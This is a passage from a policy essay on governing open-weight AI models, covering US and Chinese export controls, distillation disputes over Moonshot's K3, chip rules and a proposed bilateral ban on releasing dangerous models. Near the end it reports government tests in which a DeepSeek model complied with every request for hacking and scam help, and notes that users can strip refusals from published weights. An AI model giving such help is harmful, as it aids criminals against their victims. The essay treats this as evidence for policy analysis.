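Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation, and some highlighted K3's technical innovations. Moonshot would also have had little time to copy Fable 5 on a huge scale, because Anthropic launched it on 9 June and a US government order kept it offline for nearly three of the five weeks before K3 appeared. Distillation late in training is still possible, since it can work with fairly few examples, as DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model showed.

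Whether the accusation is true matters for trade policy but has little bearing on how dangerous K3 is, because an attacker gets the same help from the model however Moonshot trained it.

In a letter to President Trump on 22 July, start-ups writing as the Little Tech Association argued that banning Chinese open models would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few dominant American providers. NVIDIA's industry letter followed two days later. OpenAI and Google, which sell mainly closed models, soon added their names, but Anthropic did not.

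The threats against Chinese developers went mostly unfulfilled. Kratsios had opposed export controls on open models a year earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). In June 2026, a government panel had approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By mid-October, it had not listed any company over distillation or banned Chinese open models, according to China Tech Bite's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

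Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not have kept K3 from Americans anyway. ComplexDiscovery explains that the list mainly restricts what people can send to a company, while sanctions could restrict Americans' dealings with it. The Commerce Department put Z.AI, then better known as Zhipu, on the list in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

### Export controls end where publication begins

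US export law covers technology as well as goods, but generally not information that anyone can freely obtain. The Biden administration followed that principle in a January 2025 rule. The rule required a license to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but it exempted weights the developer had "published", according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

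*Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) notes that the rule also covered certain closed weights produced abroad with chips that depended on US technology. The United States therefore claimed authority over some closed models trained in other countries, but not over equally capable models whose developers had published the weights. The Trump administration began withdrawing the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

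The government tried a more direct control on 12 June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody (2026) says in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed that such a restriction is hard to sustain when people can get comparable abilities elsewhere.

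Lawfare makes a related argument that denying rivals access doesn't keep the United States ahead, noting that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order. But GLM-5.2 was months behind Anthropic's best models in hacking, so it was not a real substitute for them. The order showed that a government can have a closed model switched off within hours, which nobody could have done to GLM-5.2.

Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a foreign model, the U.S. government can restrict only what the developer needs for training. For an American model, it could also require a license to publish.

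Such a license might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In 1999 a US appeals court panel treated encryption source code as speech. Weights are a harder case, since no human can read them as a programmer reads code. Vagle (2026) considers the question open in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

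An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that controls on open models would force developers to verify their users' identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. This is a strong objection to licensing every open model, but a much weaker one to blocking the release of a model that has failed a test for biological weapons.

### Controlling chips and copying before a model exists

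Chinese developers can't legally import many of Nvidia's best chips, but they have been able to rent them in data centers abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule to close that route, effective 19 November (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a license if they go into data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also requires a license, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with US headquarters.

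The department then put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. One is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In the listing, the department cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, but Bot Mutiny points out that it didn't say any of them had done so.

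Early signs suggest these controls could slow open releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing people familiar with the companies' plans, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

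Those safeguards come from American companies rather than the government. In October, Anthropic said it had made its models' reasoning harder to extract and was detecting bulk copying. China Tech Bite reports that, by Anthropic's own account, the company cut the reasoning copiers could extract by 90 to 99 percent and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic asked other providers to do the same, since copiers can otherwise move to a less protected service. Copiers can also train on the outputs of open models, which no company can monitor.

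A longer delay would give defenders more time to fix software flaws, but developers can partly make up for scarce chips with better designs. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models three or four times as large.

The chip rule also slows harmless Chinese models as much as dangerous ones. It doesn't affect models people have already downloaded or small ones that need few chips. It might even give Chinese companies more reason to publish their models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as partly a way to compensate for its shortage of computing power.

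CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* calls computing power the deciding factor, because Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can. If so, the United States has leverage for now, but that leverage would weaken as Chinese chip production grows.

### Rules for companies that want customers

Moonshot has to follow the EU's AI Act if it offers K3 to Europeans, even though the company is Chinese. It may not qualify for the Act's lighter rules for open models, because K3's license requires companies that earn a lot from selling access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

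The threat of a fine works best on a developer with European revenue or assets. A developer can try to avoid the rules by excluding Europe from its license, as Meta did with Llama 4 and Tencent with some of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product and sells that product in the EU can then become subject to the provider's duties. Europeans can still download the files, so the exclusion shifts the legal burden to businesses that follow the law but doesn't prevent others from using the model.

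The US Congress is considering limits on what the government may buy. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defense bill would do the same for the Defense Department and cover models fine-tuned or distilled from Chinese ones. If the imaginary start-up built its insurance model on Qwen, it could be unable to sell it to the military, even if the model were safe.

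These limits make sense if the worry is that a Chinese model could leak data or contain hidden flaws, but they do little about crime. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that, in his July statement, Amodei said a ban on Chinese open models would miss the real threat because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He conceded that a ban would shield Anthropic from competition. That makes his opposition more credible, although the chip controls and action against distillation he prefers would also slow his Chinese competitors. MacCarthy also calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but wants to bar those that fail a safety review.

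Restricting only American open models could be worse than doing nothing. A second Just Security article argues that it probably wouldn't slow China and would lead universities, start-ups and governments around the world to build on Chinese models instead.

### What China is doing about its own models

China has good strategic reasons to keep publishing open models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a strategy in which a company gives the models away, sells products and services around them, and benefits when customers come to depend on them, and compares it to Huawei's approach in telecommunications. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted in August that open releases had continued, although observers had predicted since early 2025 that Beijing would force its developers to close their models.

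But Beijing may be changing course. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters had reported by late July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. Cheung and Wang describe an emerging three-tier system in which developers could freely release models with basic abilities, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. In October the government announced draft export controls that CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* calls a potential shift away from open weights.

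The tiers closely resemble the proposal to test powerful models and leave small developers alone. But Chinese officials could hold back a model because it gives China a commercial or military advantage, and still approve one that would help a foreign criminal. Keeping a model within China protects other countries only if nobody leaks it.

China has voluntary safety standards as well. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge about biological and other weapons and that criminals could adapt open models. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, voluntarily committed to safety measures that included testing their models. Z.AI and Concordia AI have since helped write the framework for open releases.

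US government tests suggest that these promises have had limited effect. CNAS reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request from CAISI for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CAISI is part of a government competing with China, but Britain's AISI also found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused hacking tasks only inconsistently. Users can remove refusals anyway, so it matters more whether Chinese developers test retrained versions and hold back the dangerous ones.

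### Could the two countries ban the same releases?

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the meeting nor the agreement dealt with open models, and the two governments have no known agreement on which model weights developers may publish.

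A ban on publishing models with certain dangerous abilities would be easier to check than most arms agreements, because missiles can be hidden but a published model is public. Each government could test its own country's models and share the results. If the Chinese government certified a Moonshot model as safe and the company published it, American testers could download it, remove the refusals and repeat the tests within days. Chinese testers could do the same with an American model. A government that gave a false report would therefore risk being caught, though by then it would be too late to recall the weights.

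K3's release suggests a way to check models earlier. Moonshot ran the model as a service for eleven days before publishing the weights, so AISI and CAISI could test it while Moonshot still had full control. An agreement could make this delay standard and extend it to a few months. Outside testers would also need a way to retrain the model, perhaps on the developer's computers.

Biology is the most promising subject for such a ban. A pandemic started by terrorists could kill people in both countries, and neither would gain a military advantage from giving everyone the same help. The two governments could also build on existing law. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2004 both voted for a UN Security Council resolution that requires every country to keep biological weapons from terrorists.

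The two sides would still have to agree on the tests, which is hard because a model's answers to written questions are a poor guide to how much it would help someone in practice. A cautious ban would block some harmless models. Sharing the most sensitive questions would also be risky, so the two sides might use harmless stand-ins, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

For hacking, a permanent ban would be much harder to agree on, because both countries want models that program well. A fixed limit would also become outdated quickly, because an attack that works on today's software may fail once companies have fixed the flaws it uses. An agreed delay before publication would probably work better. Developers could give software companies access to a strong hacking model for several months before publishing it, which would benefit banks and hospitals in both countries.

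Neither government would have to give up its own closed models or let inspectors into its weapons programs, which makes agreement more plausible. But a ban on publishing would constrain Chinese companies more, because China's best models are mostly open and America's are mostly closed. Beijing might see the ban as another way to protect American companies. The agreement would be fairer if American laboratories accepted the same tests for their closed models, as Amodei proposes.

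An agreement limited to the United States and China would cover most of the developers now near the frontier, but it wouldn't bind developers in other countries. Mistral publishes models from France, and falling training costs will eventually let developers in many more countries produce models as strong as today's best. The agreement would need new members as other countries caught up.
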